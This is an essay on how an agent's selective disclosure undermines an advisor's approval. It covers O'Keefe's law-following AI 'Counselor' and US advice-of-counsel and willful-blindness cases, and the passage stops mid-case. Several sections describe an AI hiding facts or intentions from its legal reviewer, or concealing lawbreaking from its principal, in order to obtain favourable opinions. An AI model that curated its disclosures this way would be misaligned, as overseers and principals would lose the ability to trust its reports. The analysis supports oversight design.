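# Relying on an Advisor's Approval When the Agent Controls the Facts

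## Why an approval depends on the facts behind it

People and organisations often ask an advisor to approve a risky plan before they carry it out. A lawyer judges whether the plan is legal, an auditor whether the accounts are sound, and a safety reviewer whether anyone could get hurt. The advisor seldom sees the plan itself and instead relies on a description, usually from the party that wants the approval. If the description leaves something out, the advisor can correctly approve the plan as described even though the actual plan is illegal or dangerous.

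In a hypothetical case, a furniture factory wants to keep 900 litres of lacquer thinner in a new storeroom, and the local fire rules require a permit for any site that holds more than 1,000 litres. The operations manager emails the company's lawyer to ask whether storing 900 litres of thinner requires a permit. The lawyer replies that it doesn't, because 900 litres is under the limit. But the manager knows, and doesn't mention, that the paint shop across the yard already holds 300 litres. The rule counts everything on the site, so the total would be 1,200 litres and the factory needs a permit. The lawyer's answer was wrong even though everything in the email was true and the lawyer understood the rule correctly.

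The manager is the agent, the one who plans to act and asks for approval. An agent can also be a client, a whole company or an AI system. The company is the principal, the person or body on whose behalf the agent acts. The lawyer is the advisor, whose job is to say whether the plan is lawful or safe. An advisor that is an AI system, or that can block the action, is called a reviewer. The record is everything the advisor sees or can look up when giving an opinion. Here it is one email and the fire rules, plus the site's chemical inventory if the lawyer has access to it.

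A material fact is a fact that could change the advisor's answer, alone or together with others. For example, 300 litres in a paint shop and 900 in a storeroom are each legal, but the total exceeds the limit. A manager who considered each figure separately would find nothing worth reporting. Selective disclosure means giving the advisor some material facts and withholding others, whether or not anything said is false. The manager's email is an example, even though it contains no lies.

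### How a record goes wrong

The factory could have ended up over the limit, with the lawyer's "no" on file, by several other routes:

- The manager makes a false statement, writing 900 litres when the order is for 1,200.
- The manager omits a material fact, as in the original case.
- The manager slants the summary. The paint shop does get a mention, as "some finishing products elsewhere on site", in the last line of a long message about the storeroom's excellent new sprinklers.
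- The manager draws the question too narrowly. "Does the storeroom need a permit?" invites an answer about a room, and the rule is about sites.
- Nobody looks the fact up. The manager has never asked what the paint shop keeps.
- The facts change after the approval. The paint shop was empty in March, when the lawyer replied, and took delivery of 300 litres in June.

Any of these can spoil the approval without bad intent. A false statement may be a lie, or the manager may have misread a delivery note. An omission may be deliberate, or the manager may have thought the paint shop irrelevant. The manager may word a question narrowly on purpose, or may not know the rule well enough to ask a better one. Slant is probably the hardest to classify, since people who believe in a plan describe it favourably without noticing. In the last two cases there is normally no intent, because nobody had the fact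 when the lawyer answered. There is intent only if the manager took care not to find out, or hears about the June delivery and goes on relying on the March email.

Intent affects both who deserves blame and which remedy would work. A penalty for lying would not address the delivery in June, and making approvals lapse after three months would do nothing about a manager who lies in March.

### What an agent wants from an advisor

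People consult an advisor partly for expertise. The lawyer knows where to find the fire rules and how inspectors read them. They also want a second judgment from somebody who has not spent months planning the storeroom and does not need it to open. An approval on file may also protect the company legally by helping to show later that it acted in good faith. In court this is called the advice-of-counsel defense, and it depends on the lawyer having been fully informed.

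When the record is incomplete, knowing the limit doesn't help a lawyer who has the wrong number of litres, and nobody can object to a part of the plan they haven't seen. The protection the approval offers may well fail too once someone compares the email with what is in the yard, but it looks intact until then. A board member who sees only the file can't tell whether there is thinner in the paint shop, because the file contains the same clear question, clear answer and lawyer's name either way.

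An agent who wants an advisor's expertise harms itself by withholding facts, but an agent who wants only the written approval may prefer to give the advisor few facts. Both motives can exist inside one company. The company wants to avoid a fine, while the manager wants the storeroom open by April and may have another job by the time an inspector visits.

### O'Keefe's Counselor

A proposal for AI systems that obey the law uses the same arrangement. In *Law-Following AI 1*, the first of a series of blog posts, Cullen O'Keefe (2022) described an AI that rigorously complies with a defined set of human rules, read as they would apply to a human, even if its principal would rather it did not. The AI would need to recognise when it was legally uncertain and then consult a legal expert, which O'Keefe called the "Counselor", so it would not need to know all of the law itself. The Counselor could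 be a human lawyer, though he expected at least partial automation to work better in the long run.

He set the procedure out in a few lines of pseudocode, for an AI that wants to take some action X to benefit its human principal H. The AI begins by sorting X. If X is clearly illegal, the AI does not do it. If X raises no legal doubt, the AI goes ahead. If X is "maybe-illegal", four steps follow:

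1. The AI gives the Counselor all relevant information about X "in an unbiased way".
2. It gets the Counselor's opinion on the expected legal consequences of X.
3. It weighs those consequences against the benefit to H.
4. It decides whether to do X.

The AI does this sorting before it gets any advice, so it decides whether to consult anyone at all. An AI that had never heard of fire permits would see no legal doubt about the thinner and would start moving the drums. O'Keefe counts this among the open problems: an AI has to notice its own legal uncertainty, and its design must not reward it for staying ignorant of the law.

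The disclosure step requires the AI to provide "all relevant information" without omissions and to keep it "unbiased", which rules out slanted emphasis such as the long paragraph about sprinklers. This is demanding because the AI must already know a good deal of the law it is asking about to judge which facts are relevant. The pseudocode also contains no step at which anybody checks what the AI disclosed.

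O'Keefe said the Counselor's opinion should estimate the likely outcome of an idealised legal dispute in which "everyone knew all the relevant facts". He didn't use the likely outcome in a real court because a clever enough AI system could probably lower its real liability by hiding what it knew, intended or did, or by corrupting the proceedings, and none of that would make its conduct lawful. The standard seems right, but it governs how the Counselor reasons and doesn't give the Counselor any more facts. A lawyer who doesn't know about the paint shop can't work out how a fully informed court would treat it.

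The weighing step means that the Counselor has no veto. O'Keefe thought that an AI which simply minimised illegality would be too cautious to be useful, so he proposed to count legal risk heavily and keep it to an acceptable level. Some made-up numbers show what an incomplete record does to this. Let the benefit to H be 100. Let the expected legal cost, on the same scale and with its heavy weight already included, be 150 on the full facts and 40 on the facts that the AI passed on. The AI goes ahead, and should not have. In general, writing B for the benefit and L for the weighted legal cost, withholding facts reverses the decision whenever

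L(record) < B < L(all facts).

Tripling the weight on legal risk would have stopped the AI here, since three times 40 is more than 100. But the extra weight doesn't help when missing facts leave the estimated risk near zero.

O'Keefe noted in a footnote that an AI trying to minimise the "negative signal" from the Counselor may hide relevant information from it, such as what the AI really knows or intends. Legality often depends on these facts. A false statement to a customer, for example, may be fraud if the speaker knew it was false and an honest error if not. Because these are facts about the AI itself, the Counselor cannot inspect them directly. O'Keefe suggested simulating a fair adjudication in which all parties know everything and have equal legal resources, but conceded that this presupposes an AI willing to reveal its knowledge and intentions. He classed this as an instance of "eliciting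 latent knowledge" (ELK), the unsolved problem of getting an AI to report truthfully what it knows when nobody can easily check.

The condition in that footnote matters. An AI that uses the Counselor's opinion as information about X has no reason to hide anything, because it would only mislead itself, but it would have good reason to hide things if it treated the opinion as a score. The manager had the same choice between the expertise and the piece of paper. The pseudocode does not determine which kind of AI is running it, though training presumably would. A developer who rewarded an AI for collecting favourable opinions would be pushing it towards treating them as scores, whatever its instructions about bias.

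A reader of *Law-Following AI 1* asked whether building the Counselor into the AI would lead "back to square one". The reply in the discussion under the post was that the Counselor is shorthand for working out how the law might fairly apply, and that it is "ultimately not that important" whether the AI asks another agent or does the reasoning itself. That may be true for finding out what the law is, but the difference matters for disclosure. A separate Counselor receives a message, which someone can later compare with the information the AI had. An AI that consults itself leaves no such message unless its developer logs the reasoning, and it is also judging a plan that it wants to carry out.

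### Later work on law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a law review article that develops and modifies O'Keefe's 2022 posts, argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all government, should be designed to refuse to break the law for their principals. The article is far more thorough than the posts on nearly everything, but it drops the Counselor. It says only that a law-following AI should probably consult human lawyers "in some situations", though not on every legal question, because that would make it too slow. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that AI systems, either the agents themselves or specialist "AI lawyers", will supply good legal advice at the speed the agents need. That would address a shortage of expertise, but the factory's lawyer had enough expertise, and faster advice would have been just as wrong about the site.

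In their research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues ask how to tell an AI that is making a good-faith effort to follow the law from one that is "merely offering a defense or rationalization". They consider having the AI predict how a court would rule, and add that it must not count on bribing the judge, committing perjury, illegally hiding evidence or securing a pardon. This constraint applies the 2022 standard in a new setting. It usefully rules out the argument that the thinner is legal because no court will ever hear of the paint shop, but it does not require the AI to tell its lawyer about the paint shop.

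The other passage in *Law-Following AI* offers several methods for establishing what an AI knew or intended. These include a rule that an AI "knows" whatever information someone put into it while it was running, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, and interpretability research, which tries to read a model's internal workings directly. The methods are meant for deciding whether an AI has broken a law, but they would also work for auditing a consultation. If the AI had the paint shop's inventory open and left it out of its message to the lawyer, an auditor could find the omission without the AI admitting to it. Such an audit would be better at showing which documents the AI had than what it intended, and it would miss a fact that nobody had looked up. *Law-Following AI* also warns that an AI with no inherent regard for the law might conceal its lawbreaking even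 from its own principal, who could then deny all knowledge of it. Such an AI could give its principal a lawyer's approval and let the principal believe in it.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), a critic of the framework, warns in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that the framework could reward simulating lawful behaviour over behaving lawfully. Consulting an advisor on a curated record would fit that description well. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer science has worked hard on getting an agent to do what its principal wants, and much less on loyalty and on the third parties the agent deals with. An outside advisor is one of those third parties, which may partly explain why so little work exists on what an AI should tell an advisor.

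In August 2025 more than forty scholars met in Cambridge to discuss law-following AI. The report of the meeting (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*) repeats the remark about consulting lawyers in some situations but doesn't discuss what the lawyers would be told. Much of it concerns how well AI systems reason about law, which has improved quickly. GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points above GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a standard test of legal reasoning. Participants also considered ways to record an AI's reasoning so that people could assign liability for its decisions and contest them. Such records would be the natural thing to compare with what a lawyer was told in a consultation.

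The workshop's session on mental states also bears on the 2022 footnote, though less obviously. It contrasted realists, who look for the mental state a subject experiences, with interpretivists, who ascribe whatever mental state best explains and predicts the subject's behaviour. According to the proceedings, participants split evenly when asked about humans, but most favoured some form of interpretivism for AI systems. If that majority is right, an AI's "true intention" is not a private fact that only the AI could disclose or withhold. A Counselor trying to establish it would do better to ask for the AI's instructions and the log of its past actions than for the AI's own account of its intention.

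## How courts judge reliance on advice

American courts have spent more than a century deciding what a lawyer's approval proves about the person who obtained it, most often in fraud cases. Fraud requires an intent to deceive, so a defendant may raise an advice-of-counsel defense, testifying that a lawyer called the plan legal and that he believed the lawyer. Jurors can't look inside the defendant's head, just as O'Keefe's Counselor couldn't look inside the AI, but they can examine what he told the lawyer. Much of the law concerns that disclosure.

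### The four elements

Michael Markowski was chairman of Global America, a brokerage that ran short of capital and stopped trading in January 1991. In March, examiners from the industry's self-regulator, the National Association of Securities Dealers, arrived unannounced to inspect its books. Markowski's lawyer told them to leave, one of the lawyer's partners called the police, and the firm produced no documents until May. The regulator fined Markowski $50,000 and suspended him for two years. He answered that he had relied on his lawyer. The federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont rejected that in the Second Circuit's *Markowski v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1994), and listed what he would have had to show:

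1. He made complete disclosure to the lawyer.
2. He sought advice on whether his conduct was legal.
3. He received advice that it was legal.
4. He relied on that advice in good faith.

Markowski admitted that he didn't consult the lawyer until after the first day's confrontation, so no advice could have guided his refusal that day. He also pointed to the lawyer's assurance that the documents were on their way, but the Second Circuit said that such an assurance is not legal advice. It added that even a defendant who proves all four elements has only "one factor for consideration" in his favor.

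A court needs the client's message to the lawyer, the attachments, any notes of their meetings, and evidence of what the client knew on that date to judge whether disclosure was complete. Under a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court in Chicago, jurors consider whether the defendant gave the lawyer "a full and accurate report" of all the material facts "that he knew". The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, recommended that wording in *United States v. Scully* (2017). The wording protects a factory manager who honestly did not know about the thinner in the paint shop, but perhaps not one who deliberately avoided learning about it, which is willful blindness.

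Courts don't always read "all" literally. *My Lawyer Said It Was OK* (Anello and Albert, 2018), written by two defense lawyers, describes a precedent helpful to defendants, *United States v. DeFries* (1997). Prosecutors in that case produced a "laundry list" of facts that two union leaders had not told the lawyer who approved their severance pay. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, said that no client tells a lawyer every fact and that clients often don't know which facts matter. The jury could consider the defense so long as the clients knew that the lawyer had the primary pertinent facts. This seems fair to clients who make honest omissions, but it would do little for the factory manager, because the site's total is clearly a primary fact under a rule about the whole site.

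The second element depends on what the client asked and when. The Chicago instruction requires the client to consult the lawyer before acting, to find out whether possible future conduct would be lawful. A dated question is good evidence of both the timing and the purpose. If the factory's lawyer had only drawn up a lease for the storeroom, the company would have used a lawyer without getting advice about the fire permit.

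The lawyer's answer must then cover what the client did. *Advice of Counsel*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, calls for advice on "the specific course of conduct" that the defendant followed. A written opinion is the obvious proof, but the client can also testify about oral advice, call the lawyer to testify about it, or do both, according to a summary of *Scully* on the blog Federal Tax Crimes (2018).

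Good-faith reliance means that the client believed the advice and followed it. Jurors may ask whether the advice was reasonable and whether the client thought the lawyer competent in that field. A federal trial court in Manhattan added in *SEC v. Reserve* (2012) that the lawyer must be "disinterested and independent", which would count against a lawyer who owned a share of the furniture factory.

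The burden of producing this evidence varies. Markowski, in a regulatory case, had to prove the elements himself. In a criminal trial, the defendant needs some evidence to get the defense before the jury. The Justice Department has argued in a brief that the defendant needs evidence on each element, while the D.C. Circuit said in *DeFries* that even weak or doubtful evidence was enough. Once the defense is before the jury, the defendant doesn't have to prove his good faith. The government has to prove criminal intent beyond a reasonable doubt, and the advice may give jurors a reason to doubt that intent.

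### Why advice counts as evidence about intent

The rule goes back to the Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1908). An 1878 law let people buy public timberland if they swore that they wanted it for themselves and had no deal to pass it on. Prosecutors alleged that Congressman Williamson and two other men had conspired to recruit buyers who would swear to this falsely after agreeing to hand over the land. The defendants wanted the judge to tell the jury to acquit them if they had acted in good faith on a lawyer's advice.

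In Williamson's case, the Supreme Court thought the trial judge's instruction on advice of counsel was as favourable to the defendants as it should have been. Under that instruction, a man who honestly asks a lawyer what he may lawfully do, "fully and honestly lays all the facts before his counsel", and honestly follows the advice cannot be guilty of a crime that requires unlawful intent. This holds even if the lawyer gets the law wrong. But a man who knowingly breaks the law can't use a lawyer's advice as an excuse. Williamson still won, because the trial judge had let the jury consider sworn statements that the indictment didn't cover.

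*Williamson* therefore protects a client from the lawyer's mistakes about the law. The factory's lawyer read the fire rules correctly but applied them to the wrong number of litres. If the manager knew the right number and withheld it, the rule offers no protection.

The Ninth Circuit goes further in its comment on the model instruction, citing a 1961 case, *Bisno v. United States*, for the view that advice of counsel is a circumstance indicating good faith and "not a separate and distinct defense." A separate defense, which lawyers call an affirmative defense, can succeed even if every accusation is true. Advice of counsel can't work that way in a fraud case, because someone who honestly thought the plan was lawful lacked the unlawful intent that the crime requires.

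The difference became a problem at Scully's trial, where the verdict form asked jurors to decide whether he was guilty and then whether he had "established" advice of counsel. The Second Circuit disapproved of the form because a defendant who lacked fraudulent intent was not guilty in the first place.

For the same reason, defendants can't use the argument where intent doesn't matter. *Advice of Counsel Defense Not Allowed for Tax Evasion Charges*, a court order published by Tax Notes, explains that the defense is viable where a defendant's reliance could show that they lacked the mental state the offense requires. If the fire rules penalise any company that exceeds 1,000 litres without a permit, whatever it believed, the lawyer's email cannot prevent a fine, though it might persuade an inspector to be lenient.

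Criminal contempt, which punishes disobedience of a court order, is another exception. According to the Justice Department's archived guidance page *Defenses—Good Faith Reliance Upon the Advice of Counsel*, most federal appeals courts do not accept a lawyer's advice as a defense to that charge, though a judge may consider it when setting the punishment. A 1941 decision from Philadelphia, however, treated such advice as a complete defense.

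### Raising the argument opens the file

Attorney-client privilege normally lets a client keep conversations with a lawyer secret, even from a court. A defendant who uses the lawyer's advice as a defence waives the privilege on that subject, because it would be unfair to let the defendant tell jurors the lawyer's favourable answer while hiding the question that led to it.

The waiver can apply even to defendants who would rather not mention lawyers. In *United States v. Bilzerian*, the defendant wanted to testify that he had believed it was lawful to describe the source of his funds as "personal", without facing questions about his conversations with his lawyer on the subject. The trial judge ruled that if he testified to his good faith, prosecutors could cross-examine him on the basis for it, including those conversations. The Second Circuit upheld the ruling in 1991.

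The privilege often belongs to the company rather than to the employee who spoke to the lawyer. A federal judge in New York held in 2015, in a case involving Wells Fargo, that an employee could not use the defense when his employer refused to waive the privilege. The factory manager could likewise have an email from the lawyer that supports his defense but no right to show it to anybody.

Waiver of privilege lets courts compare what the client told the lawyer with what the client knew, a check that O'Keefe's pseudocode lacks. But this happens years after the advice was given, and only if the client chooses to rely on it in court.

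### Scully's two lawyers

Defense lawyers have a serious objection to the list of elements. They argue that if advice is simply evidence about the defendant's state of mind, a lawyer's involvement should count for something even when the defendant can't prove every element. They usually cite *Scully*.

William Scully ran Pharmalogical, a company that imported foreign versions of prescription drugs and devices and sold them to American doctors below the usual price. In 2009 a doctor asked whether the company's Botox was legitimate, and Scully and his partner went to a lawyer, Richard Gertler. Gertler's opinion letter said that the company had received no notice of a violation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and had "no reason to believe" that it was breaking the law. The letter satisfied the doctor, although both statements were about what the company had heard and believed, which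 the company was better placed to know than Gertler was.

In a second letter, about a contraceptive device called Mirena, Gertler concluded that importing it from Finland for resale would not be a crime. The FDA had already told Scully that it regarded foreign-made versions of approved drugs as unapproved new drugs. Scully then began dealing in cancer drugs without getting a separate opinion.

At trial, prosecutors challenged the letters with evidence that Scully went to Gertler only after buying the products, when customers had begun to worry. Scully had falsely told Gertler that the products had FDA approval and that the company followed all the import rules. He had not told him that the company's website advertised approved products while customers sometimes received unapproved foreign equivalents, or that customs officers had seized some of the shipments because of their labelling.

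Scully also wanted to testify that a second lawyer, Peter Tomao, had told him at a meeting that the business was "completely legal". Tomao was a former federal prosecutor with experience of FDA matters. The trial judge excluded this testimony, partly because Tomao was in the courthouse every day and the defense could have called him. The jury convicted Scully on most counts, and he received five years in prison.

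The Second Circuit threw out the convictions and ordered a new trial. Scully was entitled to offer Tomao's words as evidence of his own belief without calling Tomao as a witness. Prosecutors could have cross-examined Scully, pointed out that Tomao had not backed him up, or called Tomao themselves. It was for the jury to decide whether to believe Scully. The judges made no finding that Scully had told Tomao the facts he kept from Gertler, so the decision is weaker support for relying on uninformed approvals than its reputation suggests.

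Anello and Albert see more promise in *Howard v. SEC*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 2004. Nicholas Howard, an executive at a brokerage, helped sell shares in a company that planned to build hotels in eastern Europe. The company had to refund investors if it missed a sales target, and the Securities and Exchange Commission later said some of the sales were not genuine. One buyer had paid with a loan for which the hotel company supplied the collateral. Howard had voted for that loan only after the brokerage's in-house lawyer told him an outside law firm had approved it.

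The commission argued that Howard couldn't rely on a firm he had never spoken to, but the judges held that reliance on counsel "need not be a formal defense" and can simply be evidence of good faith. They cleared him of civil fraud, saying he had seen signs that he could proceed where others had seen warnings. This case best supports the objection, and its reasoning makes good sense inside a large organisation, where the person who carries out a plan seldom briefs the lawyers.

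### Bankman-Fried and the four topics

Sam Bankman-Fried tried a similar argument. He founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and controlled Alameda Research, a trading firm. Both collapsed in November 2022. Evidence at trial showed that he had moved billions of dollars of FTX customers' money to Alameda and elsewhere while assuring them that it was safe. A jury convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

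Before the trial his lawyers said that they did not plan a formal advice-of-counsel defense. They wanted to show that lawyers had reviewed or approved several of the decisions at issue, and that this had led him to believe he was acting properly. Kaplan worried that jurors would hear about lawyers without learning what the lawyers had known. He had Bankman-Fried testify first with the jury out of the room, and prosecutors cross-examined him there on four topics. The Second Circuit's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026), which affirmed the convictions on 12 June 2026, sets out what emerged:

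- **Document retention.** FTX's lawyers helped to write the company's policies on keeping documents and to set up the automatic deletion of others. The judges identified nothing that the lawyers had not been told. Kaplan allowed this testimony because he saw no substantial risk that it would confuse the jury or be unfair to the government.
- **North Dimension.** Lawyers were involved in forming this Alameda subsidiary, and in a payment agreement between FTX and Alameda. Bankman-Fried could not recall discussing with them what North Dimension's bank account was for, or the fact that Alameda was spending FTX customers' deposits. He admitted that no lawyer had told him Alameda could spend them.
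- **Loans to executives.** Lawyers structured and documented loans from Alameda to Bankman-Fried and other FTX executives. He conceded that he had not told them the money came from FTX customers.
- **Terms of service.** Lawyers drafted FTX's agreement with its customers. Bankman-Fried did not recall discussing any particular provision with them, let alone one that allowed Alameda to borrow customer deposits.

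Kaplan excluded the last three topics because the risk of misleading the jury significantly outweighed anything the testimony could prove. The loans are the clearest example. A lawyer who drafts a sound loan agreement may give an executive good reason to think he can borrow from the firm. But if nobody told the lawyer where the money came from, the agreement is no evidence that the firm may lend him its customers' money. The lawyers may have done each job properly, but none of them had considered the conduct that prosecutors charged as fraud.

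Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that this had stopped him from presenting his defense. The Second Circuit answered that jurors might conclude that, because lawyers had handled part of the business, he was entitled to think the rest was lawful. It agreed with Kaplan about the risk of "using counsel to create a misplaced air of legality". The risk was greatest with the routine documents, since almost every company has some and a jury can learn very little from their existence.

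Can Sun, FTX's former general counsel, told the jury that Bankman-Fried wanted him to find legal grounds to justify the missing funds. When Sun replied that the facts didn't support the theories he could think of, Bankman-Fried was "not surprised at all".

In *The White Collar Appeal*, the law firm Quinn Emanuel contrasts the decision with *Scully*, where the same court insisted that jurors hear about an imperfect consultation. The firm notes that in *SpineFrontier*, the federal appeals court in Boston recently left some room for evidence that lawyers were merely present. It also criticises the rehearsal without the jury, which deprived Bankman-Fried of surprise and gave prosecutors extra material for cross-examination. That is a real disadvantage for a defendant, and a judge who holds such a hearing comes close to doing the jury's job.

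Even so, the cases are fairly consistent. A lawyer's involvement is evidence of good faith about the things the lawyer knew, but it has little value as evidence about anything else. Scully said that Tomao had approved the whole business, and the jury could have decided whether that was true. The lawyers in *Howard* had considered and approved at least one of the sales that the commission challenged. Bankman-Fried did not dispute that his lawyers lacked the relevant facts on the three excluded topics, so jurors had no approval of the charged conduct to weigh.

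### When the client only wants cover

A lawyer can also know a good deal about the plan and approve it anyway, as happened in *United States v. Novis (Denkberg)*, a mail-fraud case the Second Circuit decided on 2 June 2025. The former prosecutor Joel Cohen calls it *US v. Denkberg* in Bloomberg Government's *Advice of Counsel Safe Harbor Has Limits* (2025).

For about twelve years, Sean Novis and Gary Denkberg mailed notices telling people they had won a large cash prize, usually over a million dollars, and only had to pay a fee of $20 to $40. Those who paid, many of them elderly, got a booklet about other people's sweepstakes. The scheme took in about $80 million. Lawyers reviewed the notices throughout and approved the vast majority, sometimes with small edits. They kept approving notices after the Postal Service had made the two men sign agreements to stop mailing them.

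A jury convicted both men, and on appeal they argued that their reliance on lawyers ruled out fraudulent intent. The Second Circuit found weaknesses at nearly every step:

- The lawyers had not received all the material facts. One of them testified that nobody had told him how the mailing schedule targeted people who had already paid.
- The clients asked about advertising law. They never asked about criminal law, in which their lawyers had no expertise.
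- The lawyers' emails often warned that the Postal Service or another regulator might take a different view.
- The clients didn't always follow the advice. They went on using words that a lawyer had told them to remove, and their copywriter printed the disclaimers in small grey type after lawyers had warned that people couldn't read them.

The court added that if reliance alone were enough, a person with fraudulent intent could collect unreasonable, incomplete or "collusively constructed" advice to use as a "pretextual defense". The jury could therefore ask why the two men had gone to lawyers at all, and conclude that the advice was a sham. The court also sent its opinion to the New York authorities that discipline lawyers.

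During deliberations, the jurors asked whether someone could mislead people on purpose and still lack the intent to break the law because a lawyer had said the plan was legal. The trial judge replied that a person who intends to defraud cannot also be acting in good faith. The Second Circuit ruled similarly in *Bankman-Fried*, holding that the government had to show the defendant knew his conduct was generally wrongful, but not that he knew it was unlawful. So a lawyer's opinion that a plan is legal is of limited use to someone who knows the plan works by deceiving people.

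### The tax version

Taxpayers also use this argument, sometimes when their advisor was not a lawyer. The Ninth Circuit allows a similar jury instruction for advice from an accountant or tax preparer. In *United States v. Miller* (1981), the Fourth Circuit described reliance on an expert as a defense that defendants raise mostly in tax evasion cases.

In *Miller*, John Miller applied for a job reserved for people with low incomes and certified that his family's income was $4,500, when it was about $22,000. He testified that he had given an official at the employment agency all the figures, including his wife's salary, and that the official had checked with a supervisor and told him to count only his military pension. The official didn't remember the interview. The Fourth Circuit ordered a new trial because the judge had not told jurors that full disclosure to an expert, followed by good-faith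 reliance on the expert's advice, was a defense to the charge. One judge dissented, quoting the trial judge's observation at sentencing that the same office had told Miller on an earlier visit that his income was too high.

In civil tax disputes, a taxpayer who underpaid can avoid a penalty by showing reasonable cause and good faith. The US Tax Court gave the standard test in *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000), a case about doctors who had claimed improper deductions for a life-insurance plan:

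1. The adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify reliance.
2. The taxpayer gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information.
3. The taxpayer actually relied in good faith on the adviser's judgment.

The doctors failed the test largely because they had relied on the people selling them the insurance. The test makes the adviser's competence a separate element, which *Markowski* does not, and puts the burden of proof on the taxpayer.

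Treasury Regulation 1.6664-4(c) requires the advice to rest on all pertinent facts and circumstances, including the taxpayer's purposes in entering the transaction, and not on unreasonable assumptions. The taxpayer loses the protection if he fails to disclose a fact that he knew, "or reasonably should know", to be relevant. This is stricter than the Chicago jury instruction, which covers only material facts that the defendant knew. A manager who saw the paint shop's inventory but carelessly failed to see why it mattered might persuade a jury of his good faith. He would probably lose under the tax regulation's standard, since anybody who has read a rule about the whole site should realise that the rest of the site is relevant.

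The tax standard seems the better one to borrow for someone setting up a consultation. Criminal courts ask about intent because they are deciding whether to punish someone. A person deciding whether an approval covers a plan also needs to know about facts an honest agent forgot.

### Applying the test to a consultation

The table combines the four elements with the competence requirement from the tax cases. Failing any row is a reason not to treat the approval as covering the plan. In the factory's case, the manager fails the first row, however well he does on the others.

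| Element | Evidence needed | Usual way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Complete disclosure | The agent's request, attachments and meeting notes, compared with what the agent knew or should have known on that date | The agent describes a harmless part of the plan and leaves out the fact that makes the whole unlawful |
| Advice sought on legality | A dated question, sent before the agent acted, asking whether this particular plan is lawful | The agent asks for a document, asks about the wrong area of law, or asks after acting |
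| Advice that the conduct was legal | An answer that identifies the conduct and reaches a conclusion about it | The answer concerns a related matter, or repeats the agent's own assurances |
| Good-faith reliance | Conduct that matches the advice, and no sign that the agent knew better | The agent ignores the advisor's warnings or edits, or carries on after a regulator objects |
| Competent, independent advisor | Expertise in the relevant field and no stake in the answer | The advisor is selling the plan or works in a different field |

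## When the agent avoids learning the facts

Under the Chicago jury instruction, a client has to report the material facts "that he knew". An agent could meet that requirement by knowing very little. Suppose the factory manager sees a van unload drums outside the paint shop, guesses they hold thinner, and tells the foreman not to send him this month's inventory. If he then writes the same email about 900 litres, he has left out nothing he knows for certain.

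American courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. This doctrine is called willful blindness, though some courts call it conscious avoidance or deliberate ignorance.

### The fryer and the patent lawyer

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), which involved a consultation much like the manager's. Sunbeam, an American company, asked the Hong Kong manufacturer Pentalpha to supply deep fryers. Pentalpha bought a fryer from the French company SEB, copied everything except the cosmetic features, and hired a lawyer to check whether it had the right to use the design. It didn't tell him the design was a copy. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent, and in August 1997 he wrote that the fryer did not infringe any patents he had found. Pentalpha began selling to Sunbeam that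 month.

SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing its customers to infringe the patent, which required proof that Pentalpha knew of the patent. There was no direct evidence that it did before April 1998, when Sunbeam told it about an earlier lawsuit. A lower court thought it was enough that Pentalpha had deliberately disregarded a known risk. The Supreme Court disagreed and set out a stricter test with two requirements:

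1. The defendant believes there is a high probability that the fact exists.
2. The defendant takes deliberate action to avoid learning it.

A reckless person merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent person should have known of the risk but didn't. A manager who knows that the paint shop sometimes stocks thinner and doesn't bother to check is reckless. If it never occurs to him that a paint shop might contain thinner, he is negligent at worst. The manager who saw the drums and stopped the inventory from reaching him meets both requirements for willful blindness.

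Pentalpha lost even under the stricter test. Its chief executive, John Sham, was a named inventor on many US patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually carry no US patent markings, yet his company copied a fryer bought in Hong Kong. The justices found it "even more telling" that Sham had not told the lawyer about the copying. They could see no motive for withholding this except "to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

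A lawyer who knew the fryer was SEB's would presumably have started with SEB's patents. By withholding that fact, Pentalpha also kept itself from learning whether SEB had patented the fryer. Selective disclosure can therefore count as the deliberate action that the test requires, and a favourable opinion obtained this way may become evidence against the client.

### The smuggler's car

The doctrine is much older than *Global-Tech*, and many later courts took their wording from the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976). A stranger in a Tijuana bar offered Jewell $100 to drive a car across the border. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the rear seat. Jewell testified that he didn't know the drugs were there, though there was evidence that he knew about the compartment. The trial judge told jurors they could convict even if Jewell was not actually aware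 of the marijuana, if his ignorance came entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth".

The majority upheld the conviction for two reasons. It said that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people ordinarily "know" things they are not certain of. To support the second reason, it cited section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, an influential set of model criminal laws. Under that section, someone who realises that a fact is highly probable counts as knowing it unless he sincerely believes the opposite.

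Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on the Ninth Circuit, dissented because the jury had not been told either part of that definition. He gave the example of a child whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package on holiday in Mexico. Even if the child decides not to look inside until he gets home, he is innocent unless he has reason to think that the package probably contains drugs. The Ninth Circuit's current model instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, meets that objection. It requires awareness of a high probability as well as deliberate avoidance, and it rules out a finding of knowledge if the defendant honestly believed otherwise or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

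The Code's definition doesn't mention avoidance, so a manager who was almost sure about the thinner would count as knowing about it even if he had done nothing to avoid the inventory. *Global-Tech* is narrower because it also requires deliberate action to avoid learning the fact.

### IcomTech

In *United States v. Carmona* (15 April 2026), the Second Circuit applied the doctrine to Gustavo Rodriguez, a website designer. IcomTech claimed to be a cryptocurrency marketing business but was a Ponzi scheme. One spreadsheet showed about 24,000 people with a combined balance of $58 million. Rodriguez built the website where victims watched their supposed earnings grow. In discussions with the founder, he worried that the site might "get a lot of exposure" and look "more Ponzi-like".

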